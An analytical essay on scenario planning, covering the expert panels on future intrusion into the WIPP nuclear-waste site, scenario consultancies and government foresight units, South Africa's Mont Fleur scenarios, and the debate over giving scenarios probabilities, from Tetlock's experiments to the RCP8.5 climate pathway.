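The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant stores waste from the American nuclear weapons programme in a layer of salt 655 metres under the New Mexico desert. Federal rules required the Department of Energy to show that releases of radioactive material would stay within set limits for 10,000 years. Calculations suggested that nothing would escape from an undisturbed site for 50,000 years. The main danger was that people unaware of the waste would drill or dig into it.

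In 1990 Sandia National Laboratories, which assessed the site's safety, therefore convened 16 experts to imagine who those people might be. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes how a committee chose the experts from 126 nominees in fields such as law, physics, climatology and futures research. They toured the site, practised assigning probabilities, and each spent about two weeks on the problem.

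They worked in four teams that had the same assignment but chose their own methods, so the project is also an unplanned comparison of ways to build long-range scenarios.

| Team | How it built its futures | Estimated chance of accidental intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Listed ways to disturb the site, then worked back to societies that might do so | 4 per cent for oil and gas drilling |
| Southwest | Wrote stories about gaining or losing technical knowledge and political control | 1 to 25 per cent overall |
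| Washington A | Described four ways in which society might use natural resources | 7 to 50 per cent overall |
| Washington B | Combined levels of wealth and technology, government control, climate and resource prices | 1 per cent for oil and gas drilling |

Three of Washington A's four futures closely resemble Dator's: continuity, a breakdown caused by war or political change, and a steady state with heavy recycling. The fourth is a huge increase in resource use, whereas Dator's is a transformation. This gives Dator's typology some support, though experts who had read the same books might well produce similar lists.

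The estimates measure different things, and Sandia declined to combine them. They could vary widely even within a team. Three members of the Boston team put the chance that somebody would drill a waste-disposal well into the site at 1, 29 and 82 per cent. The teams agreed much more closely on the qualitative judgement that the United States was unlikely to control the site for 10,000 years.

The Southwest team's calculation shows how a scenario can be informative even when its probabilities are guesses. One member estimated a 40 per cent chance that technical knowledge declines and later recovers, and a 10 per cent chance that people in such a future break into the site. Multiplied together, these give 4 per cent, nearly all of that member's total of 4.1 per cent. The danger is that people would relearn how to drill before they relearned what radiation was. Someone who doubts both numbers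 can still see that a warning must make sense to people who can drill but don't know about radiation.

The team made a mistake when checking these figures. Drillers had sunk about one well a year in the surrounding 400 square miles, so the half square mile above the waste had a roughly 0.1 per cent chance of being drilled each year. Benford and colleagues wrote that if such drilling went on for a century in total, the chance would be 1 per cent. Their own figures give about 10 per cent, which is still within their published range but well above the "few percent" that they said the check supported.

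*Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) describes how a second panel then designed the warnings. Its 13 experts, including linguists, anthropologists, astronomers and an artist, worked in two teams. Both teams proposed large earth banks around the site, with granite slabs that carried messages in several languages at different levels of detail. They wanted cheap materials that nobody would steal. One team gave the banks a jagged, menacing shape to make the place feel unpleasant, while the other relied more on pictures.

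Two of the four earlier teams had suggested that planners consider leaving the site unmarked, because markers attract the curious. Benford and colleagues pointed out that Tutankhamun's tomb escaped robbers because rubble hid it. One of the marker teams rejected the idea of an unmarked site because companies were already mining and drilling for oil nearby.

The marker experts were more confident that their markers would last than that people would understand them. For a future with less technology than today, the first team's members gave the markers a 60 to 85 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. If the markers did last, the members gave somebody drilling for water only a 1 to 50 per cent chance of understanding them, and four of the six said 2 per cent or less.

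The Department of Energy later asked to assume that markers, archives and similar measures would reduce the likelihood of intrusion by 99 per cent for the first 700 years. The Environmental Protection Agency, which set the rules, refused in its May 1998 decision on the site because the department had not derived the figure from expert judgment in the way the agency expected, even though the department had already paid for two expert panels. The panels' estimates would not have helped it much. For water drilling 500 years after closure, multiplying the chance that the markers survive by the chance that people understand them gives no more than 97 per cent for any of the experts, and only 54 per cent for one of them in a future with less technology than today. The department was also counting archives, which might have raised the figure. The agency nevertheless approved the site, which opened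 in 1999. The department does not have to build the permanent markers until the site closes.

### Is this about the future or the present?

Critics of very long-range scenario work object that it is really about the present, a remark Philip Bobbitt made in praise of Shell's scenario planning. The nuclear-waste panels provide plenty of evidence for the objection. The Southwest team imagined the American Southwest joining northern Mexico in a "Free State of Chihuahua", and supported the idea by pointing to the Soviet Union, which was breaking up as they wrote. In another of their stories, Congress debates in 2020 whether to use the site's empty buildings for homeless people or prisoners, both familiar worries in 1990. The team itself complained that existing plans for markers assumed visitors much like twentieth-century archaeologists.

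The rules assumed, even more than the experts did, that the future would resemble the present. They did not require the department to consider any intrusion more severe than drilling for resources, or more than 30 boreholes per square kilometre in 10,000 years. The Southwest team thought that a drilling rig of the 120th century might dig out the whole site in a day. That possibility could influence the design of the markers but not the official calculation of risk.

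Hora and colleagues reply that analysts cannot avoid judgments of this kind and can only choose whether to make them openly. The waste will stay in the salt whether or not anybody imagines who might find it, and leaving it unmarked would also affect those people. This is a good reason to state assumptions about the distant future, but a weaker one to trust the probabilities that experts attach to them.

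Relying on the present is not always a fault. The Southwest team visited the site of a government underground nuclear explosion, about six miles from the waste site. Less than thirty years after the explosion, the only marker had weathered and shifted, and its inscription described the test more than the danger below. That observation is better evidence of how governments treat remote sites than any story about the year 12,000.

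The panels met too late to have much influence on the decision to bury waste at the site. Congress had authorised the site in 1979, and workers had dug more than ten miles of tunnels and shafts by late 1989, a year before the first experts met. The experts could still affect the warnings and the risk calculation. London's planners, by contrast, wrote down the later choices before anybody had made them. Benford and colleagues wanted a similar approach in New Mexico, with a standing group that would keep revising the scenarios and the markers as conditions changed. The group would need a government willing to maintain it, and the team estimated a one in 1,000 chance that the United States would control the region for the full 10,000 years.

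## Who practises scenario planning, and what do they deliver?

Consultants do much of the world's scenario planning, mostly for large companies and public bodies. Some governments have their own units, and a few institutes and business schools both teach and practise the method. A client may get a set of stories, a strategic plan, a few days of workshops or just conversations with well-informed people. Most fees and many of the scenarios are kept private.

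### From research institutes to a club

Companies could buy help with scenarios from the start. In December 1969, Kahn's Hudson Institute began a study of "the corporate environment", meaning the social, political and technological forces around a company. According to Fosbrook, the institute offered scenarios to companies that had lost faith in numerical forecasts.

The Stanford Research Institute in California, now called SRI, was another early supplier. SRI's *Scenario planning* lists Shell, the oil company ARCO and the chemicals company DuPont as users of its approach. Shell's veterans trace their method to Kahn, so SRI's claim about Shell may refer to a later period. Peter Schwartz, who had worked on scenarios at SRI, moved to London in 1982 to lead Shell's scenario team. Strategic Business Insights, an SRI spin-off, now sells the service.

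*Scenarios for Strategic Business Planning*, a case history from 1986, describes how Battelle, a research organisation in Ohio, worked with Goodyear Aerospace, a defence supplier, on scenarios of the international situation and American defence spending up to 1995. They then derived business plans from the scenarios. The case history calls this work forecasting, a word that most planners who followed Shell's approach would have avoided.

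Former RAND researchers founded the non-profit Institute for the Future in Connecticut in 1968 and soon moved it to California. Thorkil Kristensen, a former head of the OECD, founded the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, also a non-profit, around 1970. Both offer memberships and training as well as single projects, so some clients pay for a steady supply of ideas about the future rather than for help with one decision.

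Global Business Network (GBN) took that idea furthest. Schwartz started it in his basement in Berkeley in the late 1980s with several friends, including Napier Collyns from Shell and Jay Ogilvy, who had also worked at SRI. The Irish Times' *What is GBN?* describes a "collaborative learning network" of dozens of companies and more than 100 professionals, among them the musician Brian Eno, the novelist William Gibson and the sociologist Sherry Turkle. GBN called them its "remarkable people", a term it took from Wack.

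GBN is one of the few scenario-planning firms whose prices are on record. According to doc.surf's *global business network*, which cites *The Economist*, it had nearly 100 clients in 1998, including IBM, AT&T and the government of Singapore. Each paid $35,000 a year for membership (about $70,000 in today's money) and extra for custom scenarios. A hundred memberships would have brought in $3.5 million a year. *The Irish Times* called GBN a "$4.5-million agency". If that was its annual revenue at around the same time, clients spent far more on membership than on custom scenarios.

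The consulting firm Monitor bought GBN in about 2001 but let it keep its own character. Sinica's *The Art of the Plausible* recalls a book-filled office near San Francisco that was "part pre-War Vienna, part Silicon Valley", with many of America's largest companies as clients. Deloitte acquired Monitor in 2013 and GBN closed. Schwartz had already left for the software company Salesforce, where he set up an in-house foresight team.

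Collyns had noticed a decline well before that. According to strategy+business, he said at a Shell anniversary in 2002 that Shell's first insights had taken years of research and many rounds of revision. He said other organisations had since reduced the method to a three- or four-day workshop, after which people went back to business as usual.

### How long a project lasts and what it costs

The best figures on scenario planning projects come from the Oxford Scenarios Programme at Oxford University's business school, where executives and officials spend an intensive week building scenarios for real organisations. In *Exploring How Experience and Learning Curves Decrease the Time Invested*, Ramirez, Bhatti and Tapinose (2019) wrote to 575 former participants and analysed 128 projects those participants had since worked on. About half the organisations were businesses. The rest were non-profit,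 with government the most common field of work.

At least half of the projects lasted more than a month, so Collyns's three-day workshop was not typical of this group. Decision-makers helped define the scenarios in 69 per cent of projects, and the intended users did so in 75 per cent. About four in five projects produced written stories, and about half produced diagrams of causes and effects. These figures probably make the field look better than it is, because these planners had all taken a demanding course and only 28 per cent of those contacted gave usable answers.

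While a project was running, the typical respondent spent 20 to 40 per cent of their working time on it, or four to eight days in a month of 20 working days. A two-day workshop for 20 managers would take another 40 days of staff time, so the participants may well cost more than the planner, although the survey did not ask about money.

Ramirez and colleagues conclude that scenario planning takes less time than people expect, since 62 respondents spent less time than planned and only five spent more. But the questionnaire asked how much time they had *wanted* to devote. Someone who wanted to spend three days a week and spent only one may have been busy with other work rather than efficient.

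They also conclude that projects take less time in large organisations and in those that do a lot of scenario planning, but their own correlations suggest the opposite. The share of time that respondents spent rose slightly with the number of employees (a correlation of 0.19) and with the amount of scenario planning in the organisation (0.22). Experience may still make planners faster, but these results do not show it.

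Some projects are much larger. At Sasol, a South African energy company, managers spent a year on an exercise in which people throughout the company helped write and publish a book of scenarios. Kleiner reported that they felt more confident about taking risks afterwards, but it was too early to say whether the company had gained. Sasol kept the book's contents strictly private.

The large strategy consultancies sell scenarios alongside other services. McKinsey's *The art, science, and technology of geopolitical scenario planning* lists five services: scanning for risks over the next year or two, scenario planning, contingency plans, crisis simulations, and exercises in which teams play adversaries. Clients can therefore receive a dashboard of political risks or instructions for evacuating staff. One private equity firm ran an exercise on a conflict in the Taiwan Strait for the companies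 it owned.

McKinsey also wants its clients to work out how each scenario would affect their results, and to concentrate on a few large decisions. To keep the work manageable, it tells them to assume in every scenario that plants will operate and deliveries will continue. This advice is risky because it treats business as usual as a predetermined element. Many plants closed in the spring of 2020, and a company that had followed the advice would have had no scenario for that.

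### Units inside governments

Singapore has one of the longest records of scenario planning at the centre of a government. Its defence ministry began using the method in the 1980s with help from Shell, and in 1995 the government opened a Scenario Planning Office under the prime minister. Officials write national scenarios every few years for ministries to use in their planning. In 2009 the government added the Centre for Strategic Futures, partly to look for shocks that ordinary scenarios leave out.

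In Britain, the Government Office for Science runs long projects on single subjects and publishes a toolkit for officials who want to run their own exercises. In 2004, the programme it inherited produced a study of flooding that combined scenarios of British society with climate projections up to the 2080s. For a department planning a flood budget, a study like this comes closer to an answer than the toolkit, which provides a method.

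The European Commission has published strategic foresight reports since 2020, but its best-known scenarios come from a 2017 white paper. The paper described five ways the European Union might develop by 2025, from keeping little more than the single market to doing much more together. Most planners would call these options rather than scenarios, because the member governments could choose among them. A government's scenarios can easily become policy options in this way.

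The US National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of the country's intelligence agencies, began its *Global Trends* series in 1997. It published a new edition every four or five years, each looking 15 to 20 years ahead. The 2021 edition described five possible worlds in 2040.

The Strategic Futures Group, the office that wrote the series, closed in 2025. On 20 August that year, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) announced a reorganisation under its director, Tulsi Gabbard. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* lists the group among the units she was eliminating, and Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) confirms that the whole group would be eliminated. According to an opinion column, QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, Gabbard also cancelled an edition that the group had already drafted.

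ODNI accused the group of neglecting its purpose and of breaking professional standards in the draft to promote a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security ...". Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* repeats a more specific explanation that former officials gave the New York Times. They said the report's warnings about climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

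Outsiders cannot judge the quality of an unpublished draft, but disagreement with a president's priorities is not evidence of poor analysis. A report about the next 20 years should be able to question the priorities of a government that will leave office within four years.

The council itself still exists, but it is weaker. In *Estimating the estimators*, Griffin describes a year of cuts at ODNI in which the official responsible for the council left in June 2026, and several of its senior staff reportedly did too. Gabbard had resigned in May, and the Senate confirmed her successor, Jay Clayton, in July.

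### South Africa: scenarios for a political settlement

In South Africa, scenario planners wrote for the whole country. After leaving Shell, Wack advised the mining company Anglo American. He told its executives that their cheap gold depended on people working in horrible conditions for very low wages, and that this would not last. One of them, Clem Sunter, developed the argument into two scenarios. On the "low road" white South Africans fought to keep apartheid, and on the "high road" they accepted a multiracial society and the economy grew. His 1987 book presenting these scenarios became a bestseller.

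The Mont Fleur scenarios of 1991 and 1992 came from a more varied group. Twenty-two politicians, activists, academics and business people, many of them political opponents, met near Stellenbosch, with Adam Kahane of Shell as facilitator. Their four scenarios came from three questions asked in order, instead of from a matrix:

- Will the parties negotiate a settlement? If not, the government has its head in the sand, and the result is "Ostrich".
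- Will the transition be quick and decisive? If not, a weak government drifts in "Lame Duck".
- Will the new government's economic policies be sustainable? If not, it spends too much and crashes in "Icarus". If they are, the country rises slowly and together in "Flight of the Flamingos".

The group had no client with a decision to test. It published the stories in a newspaper supplement and a video, and members presented them to political parties, companies and other organisations.

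Kleiner credits scenario planning with "a major role" in the peaceful end of apartheid. Mont Fleur cannot have started the process, because the government legalised the African National Congress (ANC) and released Nelson Mandela in February 1990, more than a year before the group met. Sunter's book appeared early enough to have done so, but it may have sold well because white readers were already changing their minds.

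The narrower claim that Mont Fleur influenced the new government's spending is easier to believe. Two ANC participants, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, later ran the finance ministry and the central bank, and the government avoided the overspending described in the "Icarus" scenario. But foreign investors were also pressing for restraint, so it might have done so anyway. More directly, Mont Fleur got people who disagreed about almost everything to put their names to the same four scenarios.

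### How many organisations use scenarios

Malaska (1985) reports in *Multiple scenario approach and strategic behaviour in European companies* that surveys of the thousand largest American companies found growing interest in scenario planning between 1977 and 1981, and that large companies in Western Europe showed similar interest. For later years, van der Merwe's *Foreword* cites figures from *The Economist* on a regular survey by the consulting firm Bain. The most recent figures come from McKinsey and from the Association for Financial Professionals' *AFP Survey Reveals Structured Scenario Planning Separates Top-Performing Corporate Finance Teams* (2026).

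| Survey | Who answered | Use of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Linneman and Klein, early 1980s | The thousand largest American industrial firms | Almost half (an estimate) |
| Bain, 1999 and 2006 | Companies that Bain surveyed about management tools | 40 per cent, then 70 per cent |
| Association for Financial Professionals, 2025 | 332 finance staff, in organisations of all sizes worldwide | 38 per cent |
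| McKinsey, recent | Respondents to a survey on geopolitical risk | Under 30 per cent use foresight tools to guide decisions |

These surveys differ too much for their figures to show that use rose and then fell. The early ones covered only the largest American companies, while the Association for Financial Professionals asked finance staff, including some in small firms, how they managed risk. The association defined structured scenario planning as considering a range of circumstances and projecting their outcomes. This definition excludes sensitivity analysis, but a team that budgets for high, medium and low sales could probably still say it used scenario planning.

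McKinsey set a stricter test of use by asking whether the tools guide decisions, but it covered a broader range of methods by including other kinds of foresight. Its article gives the share of organisations that do no scenario analysis as a third in the text and half in a chart heading. Schoemaker and Phadnis say that executives' interest is growing. They may well be right, but no one has surveyed the same kind of company with the same question for long enough to show it.

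### Scenarios as advertising

Clients cannot directly inspect the quality of a scenario about 2040, so they tend to judge the person offering it. Fosbrook dates the rise of "thought leaders", experts whose public ideas attract business, to the mid-1980s.

Consultants rely on their reputations to win clients, which gives them a reason to publish striking scenarios and to conclude that clients need help. McKinsey's *Navigating geopolitical uncertainty* reports that 62 per cent of executives said specialist advice would make them more confident, more than chose any other kind of support. The executives may have meant it, but McKinsey has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells specialist advice.

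Consultants also have a reason to avoid upsetting a client. During the dot-com boom, Kleiner wrote four scenarios for an internet company. Three described easy success, and in the fourth, "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet start-ups. He tried and failed to get the managers to take "Gruel" seriously. The company did not survive. He later thought he should have told them "Gruel" was bound to happen, which would have taken more confidence than he had at the time.

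The COVID-19 pandemic led to a large number of free scenarios. Crawford and Wright (2022), in *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, collected 213 of them from 43 publications, most of which appeared in the first half of 2020. They judged the process by whether the people affected took part, and whether the planners used a structured method and revised the scenarios as events unfolded. A good set also had to contain several scenarios, show how different forces and powerful actors affected one another, and describe what the people affected could do. Two raters who did not know the researchers' expectations classified every scenario.

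Most did badly. Authors with no connection to the organisations or communities concerned wrote 77 per cent of the scenarios without outside participants. Decision-makers took part in only five publications. About three quarters of the scenarios were simple snapshots, often a paragraph or a few bullet points, with little about how events would lead there. The most common set had three scenarios, typically a best case, a worst case and something in between. The Economist Intelligence Unit presented 48 scenarios in one publication, mostly about countries, oil and the world economy. By contrast, the scenarios that decision-makers helped write were about patients, students and staff.

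Five organisations returned to their scenarios, but most did not rewrite any. The accounting firm PwC reprinted its two scenarios word for word a month later with new data. Another group left its scenarios unchanged and tracked which one the world was following, which is a reasonable use of them. Only Vision Foresight Strategy, a small consultancy, clearly reworked the worst of its old scenarios.

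Of the 43 publications in Crawford and Wright's dataset, 16 (37 per cent) included implications for action. Crawford and Wright mistakenly report 7.5 per cent because they divided the 16 publications by the 213 scenarios. Some of the advice was vague, such as "Keep strict measures in place". Deloitte said that its scenarios should prompt readers to ask questions about "next steps", and offered its services to explore the implications. Firms may publish general scenarios for free because they sell the specific advice.

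The criteria are open to dispute. They favour participation, which Crawford and Wright already believed in, and one of the five publications that involved decision-makers came from Wright's university. A simple scenario that reaches a hospital manager in March may also be more useful than an elaborate one that arrives in July. The study could not measure whether any of the scenarios helped their readers. *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method* (Curnin, Brooks and Brooks, 2025) proposes another way to check quality, but checking a scenario's text cannot measure its effect on readers either.

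The sample probably makes the profession look worse than it is. Consultancies publish scenarios to attract clients, while companies and governments tend to keep theirs private. Only 17 per cent of the publications were in-house documents, even though the researchers wrote to organisations asking for them.

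## Should scenarios be given probabilities?

The port's board could compare its options in four scenarios without estimating how likely each one was. Planners in the intuitive logics school usually see this as a strength, while decision analysts tend to think it avoids the hard part. Nobody can give a sound probability to a detailed story about the next twenty years, but a board choosing between building and waiting has to act on some view of how likely trade is to grow. The board can calculate how likely growth would have to be to change its decision.

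### Reasons to leave probabilities out

The most basic objection is that planners have nothing to base the numbers on. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, reviewed when experts' probabilities can be trusted. American weather forecasters do well because they have plenty of data, practise constantly and soon find out whether it rained. Experience alone is not enough. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in one study they were no better than other people at judging how often particular hands come up, perhaps because they had no reason to keep track.

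A port director, by contrast, sees how one twenty-year forecast turns out in her career, and she may influence the result. If she expects trade to fall and decides to wait, shipping lines may go elsewhere, and her forecast will seem to have been right. The review concludes that when events are too far off for forecasts to be checked, an analyst can only make sure that the probabilities are consistent with one another.

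Experts may also disagree about probabilities, and a single agreed figure hides that disagreement. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, add that policymakers find probabilities most credible when the numbers fit their own values and priorities. The researchers also warn that people tend to treat any probability distribution as a fact about the world, even when little evidence supports it.

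Probabilities can also draw attention to the most likely scenario. If the port's team gave its four scenarios probabilities of 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent, the board might well plan for the first, even though the team thinks it probably won't happen. Leaving out the numbers does not entirely prevent this, since Shell's managers tended to pick the middle of three scenarios even without probabilities.

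Finally, giving scenarios probabilities can turn exploration into prediction. A team that has to defend its figures may drop the strange scenarios and argue over whether another should get 20 or 25 per cent. Kahn, whom Farber and Lakhtakia quote, insisted that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device", but Wack himself broke this rule with his "three miracles".

### The weights behind a choice

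The large expansion does better if trade is high, and the staged one if trade is low. Choosing between them means deciding how much weight to give each possibility, even if nobody says so.

Let *p* be the probability of high trade, and suppose that strict and lax carbon rules are equally likely at either level of trade. On the payoffs in the port's table, the large expansion gains 120 on average when trade is high and loses 50 when it is low. The staged expansion gains 80 and loses 5. Their expected payoffs are:

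- Large expansion: 120*p* − 50(1 − *p*)
- Staged expansion: 80*p* − 5(1 − *p*)

The large expansion is better than staging when 40*p* is greater than 45(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above about 0.53. Waiting is best only if *p* is below about 0.10. A board that chooses staging is therefore acting as if the chance of high trade were between about 10 and 53 per cent. But a board that put the chance at 60 per cent might still choose staging because its debts made a large loss intolerable. The weights implied by its choice would then reflect fear of loss as well as likelihood.

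Minimax regret uses no probabilities, as a supporter could point out, but under this rule adding an option that nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. That cannot happen with a fixed *p*. Adding the giant expansion moved the board from staging to the large expansion, as if its estimate of *p* had risen past 0.53, although it had learned nothing new about trade.

The threshold is useful because the directors only have to agree on which side of 0.53 *p* falls. The threshold ranges from 0.44 to 0.63, depending on how likely strict carbon rules are at each level of trade. Whatever their views on carbon rules, a director who puts high trade at 70 per cent should prefer the large expansion, and one who puts it at 40 per cent should prefer staging to the large expansion.

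Lempert and colleagues recommend much the same approach for climate policy. They describe a study that identified a robust strategy for cutting emissions, then calculated how likely severe damage and a highly variable climate would have to be before another strategy became better. A probability used this way is a threshold at which the decision would change, rather than a forecast. They concede that ordinary forecasting is probably more useful where the science is well understood or where there are few ways to hedge.

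If the directors' estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7, they cannot choose between the options using the threshold alone. But the directors can still improve the options. Buying the land early, which raised the payoff for staging from 90 to 110 in one scenario, would raise the threshold from 0.53 to 0.60.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Suppose the port's story of a tariff war has six steps, each 80 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all six happen is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. But a reader who finds every step believable will probably find the whole story believable too, and each added detail may make it more so.

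Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, published in 1983, they described an outspoken woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second answer, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

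Some critics think the students took "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. Another of the experiments avoids that problem and is closer to scenario planning. At a forecasting conference in 1982, one group, mostly professional analysts, estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A separate group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. Both groups thought their event very unlikely, but the second group's estimates were about three times as high. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break in relations, and good scenario writers supply such reasons.

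In a related effect, people tend to give an event a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately. Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students about the cause of death of a randomly chosen American and published the results in 1994. One group gave natural causes a 58 per cent chance. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73 per cent.

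Such an increase is sometimes reasonable. A port director who had never thought of a rival port should think low trade more likely once somebody mentions one. The increase is certainly a mistake only when the probabilities people give to mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100 per cent.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a good check on a persuasive story, but it doesn't reliably give the story's probability. The sequence has a 12 per cent chance if each step is really 70 per cent likely, and a 53 per cent chance if each is 90 per cent likely. Wright and colleagues found little evidence that breaking a judgment into parts and recombining them makes it more accurate, and they warn that recombining magnifies any consistent error. The 26 per cent also applies only to that one sequence, and trade could fall in many other ways.

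### Tetlock's exercises with political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from political experts, and in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he tested whether scenarios improved those forecasts. He had experts imagine how Canada might break up and how Japan's economy might develop, and compared the probabilities they gave before and after. Scenario consultants say that exercises like these cure overconfidence.

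Econlib (2006) reports that the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent before the Canadian exercise and an average of 158 per cent after it. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, more detailed scenarios inflated the estimates more. The effect was also larger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same.

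Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily doubt themselves. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but the exercises confused them more, especially in their own fields. Hedgehogs dismissed stories that did not fit their theories, so the exercises had little effect on the people who most needed to doubt themselves. When Tetlock pointed out the impossible totals, hedgehogs moved back towards their original estimates, while foxes moved towards those they had formed during the exercise.

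The evidence that scenarios made the forecasts less accurate is weaker. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the foxes' scores got worse and the hedgehogs' did not change, but LeCompte describes the evidence as limited. It comes from only two topics, and the outcome of one was close. Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by little more than one percentage point, and a vote the other way might have made the inflated estimates look justified. The totals are more damaging because 158 per cent would have been wrong whatever happened.

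Both sides can use this result. Opponents of probabilities can say that people who have just written vivid stories cannot reliably estimate how likely those stories are. Supporters can reply that the experts' beliefs would have been just as distorted if nobody had asked for numbers, and that Tetlock could not have detected the distortion without them. A team that wants probabilities should therefore estimate them before it writes the stories, using a short list of outcomes that cannot happen together, and then check that they add up to 100 per cent.

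### The climate scenarios of 2000

The best-known argument over probabilities involved the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. In a 2000 report, it published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions to 2100, produced with six computer models. The writers declined to say which were more likely. They argued that scenarios help people assess systems that are inherently unpredictable or poorly understood.

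Climate scientists then used the scenarios to estimate that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, but they gave no indication of likelihood within that range (IPCC, 2007). The top of the previous range had been 3.5°C, so readers wanted to know how seriously to take the new figure. Some of the combinations that led to high emissions, such as fast growth in both population and income per person, also looked less likely than others.

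The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001) that combating global warming requires first assessing how likely it is. He expected that without probabilities, people would pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. Other researchers soon estimated probabilities. John Reilly and colleagues put the 90 per cent range for warming at 1.1 to 4.5°C, while Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper used different methods and got 1.7 to 4.9°C.

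Two months later, two of the scenario writers replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". The IPCC's lead authors for its 2001 report agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a century-long climate forecast was well enough accepted to pass review. But another part of the IPCC's work that year described subjective judgments of likelihood as unavoidable for many important climatic events.

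These positions are easier to reconcile if one separates the two uncertainties that the warming range combined, which are how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and how much people will emit. Researchers can estimate probabilities for the first by comparing models with temperature records. Emissions depend on choices that governments have yet to make, partly in response to the scenarios themselves. The IPCC also reports the opposing argument that if experts won't assign probabilities, decision-makers will assign their own, without the techniques experts have for controlling bias.

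In 2004, Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme distinguished between a scenario that describes one exact future and a scenario that stands for a cluster of similar futures. An exact scenario has a vanishingly small probability because there are infinitely many possible futures, but people can judge one cluster more or less likely than another. The port's *p* should therefore refer to something like traffic growth above 2 per cent a year, not to the story about cheap fuel.

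### The highest pathway as "business as usual"

People did pick scenarios, much as Schneider had expected. In *The worst-case scenario* (2009), Schneider himself described the fossil-intensive A1FI scenario as business as usual, while noting that the IPCC had called all its scenarios "equally sound".

The argument intensified over RCP8.5, the highest of four pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2011. It is named for its 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating in 2100. It had no assigned probability, but many studies called it business as usual and reported its effects as what would happen without new climate policies. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading in *Nature*, because the pathway required an enormous expansion of coal use. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 had stayed within 1 per cent of the pathway.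 That is a fair defence of using RCP8.5 for the next few decades, but the pathways differ little over their first fifteen years, so the match is weak evidence about 2100.

Expert opinion has since moved towards Hausfather and Peters. In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, Ho, Budescu and Bosetti (2019) had already reported that experts judged some such scenarios more likely than others. In its 2021 report, the IPCC said that emissions as high as RCP8.5 had a low likelihood, given recent developments in energy. The researchers who designed the next set of scenarios for climate models, led by Detlef van Vuuren, went further. They called emissions that high implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends, and gave their new high scenario lower emissions.

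Schneider was right about what users would do, and the IPCC eventually made a rough judgment of the kind he wanted. But the scenario writers also had a point, because a panel that assigned precise probabilities in 2000 would probably have misjudged how cheap solar power would become. A brief note on which scenarios were extreme, revised every few years, would have prevented much of the confusion. Planners can still use RCP8.5 to test a sea wall or a power grid, since the climate may respond more strongly than expected to lower emissions, but they should call it a stress test.

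### Asking for surprises instead

Plausibility may be a poor guide to extremes, though Van Vuuren and his colleagues used it to discard the highest emissions. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues argue that people judge both plausibility and probability by what has happened before. If so, the standard procedure of asking for "plausible" extremes will not broaden anyone's thinking much. They propose that teams instead ask for "surprising" values at each end of an axis.

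They tested the idea online with 264 non-expert graduates. Participants saw diagrams of the forces behind deaths from COVID-19 in England and house prices in the United Kingdom, with a simple diagram for one subject and a more complex one for the other. They also saw the figures for August 2021, when there were 2,989 deaths and the median house price was £264,244. Participants then gave a high and a low value for deaths six months later and for prices a year later. A third were asked for "probable" values, a third for "plausible" ones and a third for "surprising" ones.

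The table shows the average gap between the high and low values.

| Word used | House prices, simple diagram | House prices, complex diagram | Monthly deaths, simple diagram | Monthly deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,000 | £85,000 | 5,100 | 5,200 |
| Plausible | £100,000 | £83,000 | 4,000 | 10,700 |
| Surprising | £174,000 | £213,000 | 39,900 | 10,100 |

For house prices, the range was roughly twice as wide when people gave "surprising" values instead of plausible ones. The result for deaths is less reliable. With the complex diagram, people who gave surprising values had a slightly narrower range than those who gave plausible ones. With the simple diagram, the average range was large, but the standard deviation was about three times the average, so a few enormous answers probably account for most of that average.

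The claim that people treat "plausible" and "probable" alike is also weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Derbyshire and colleagues found no significant difference between the plausible and probable ranges for deaths, but the plausible range for house prices was significantly wider on their one-sided test.

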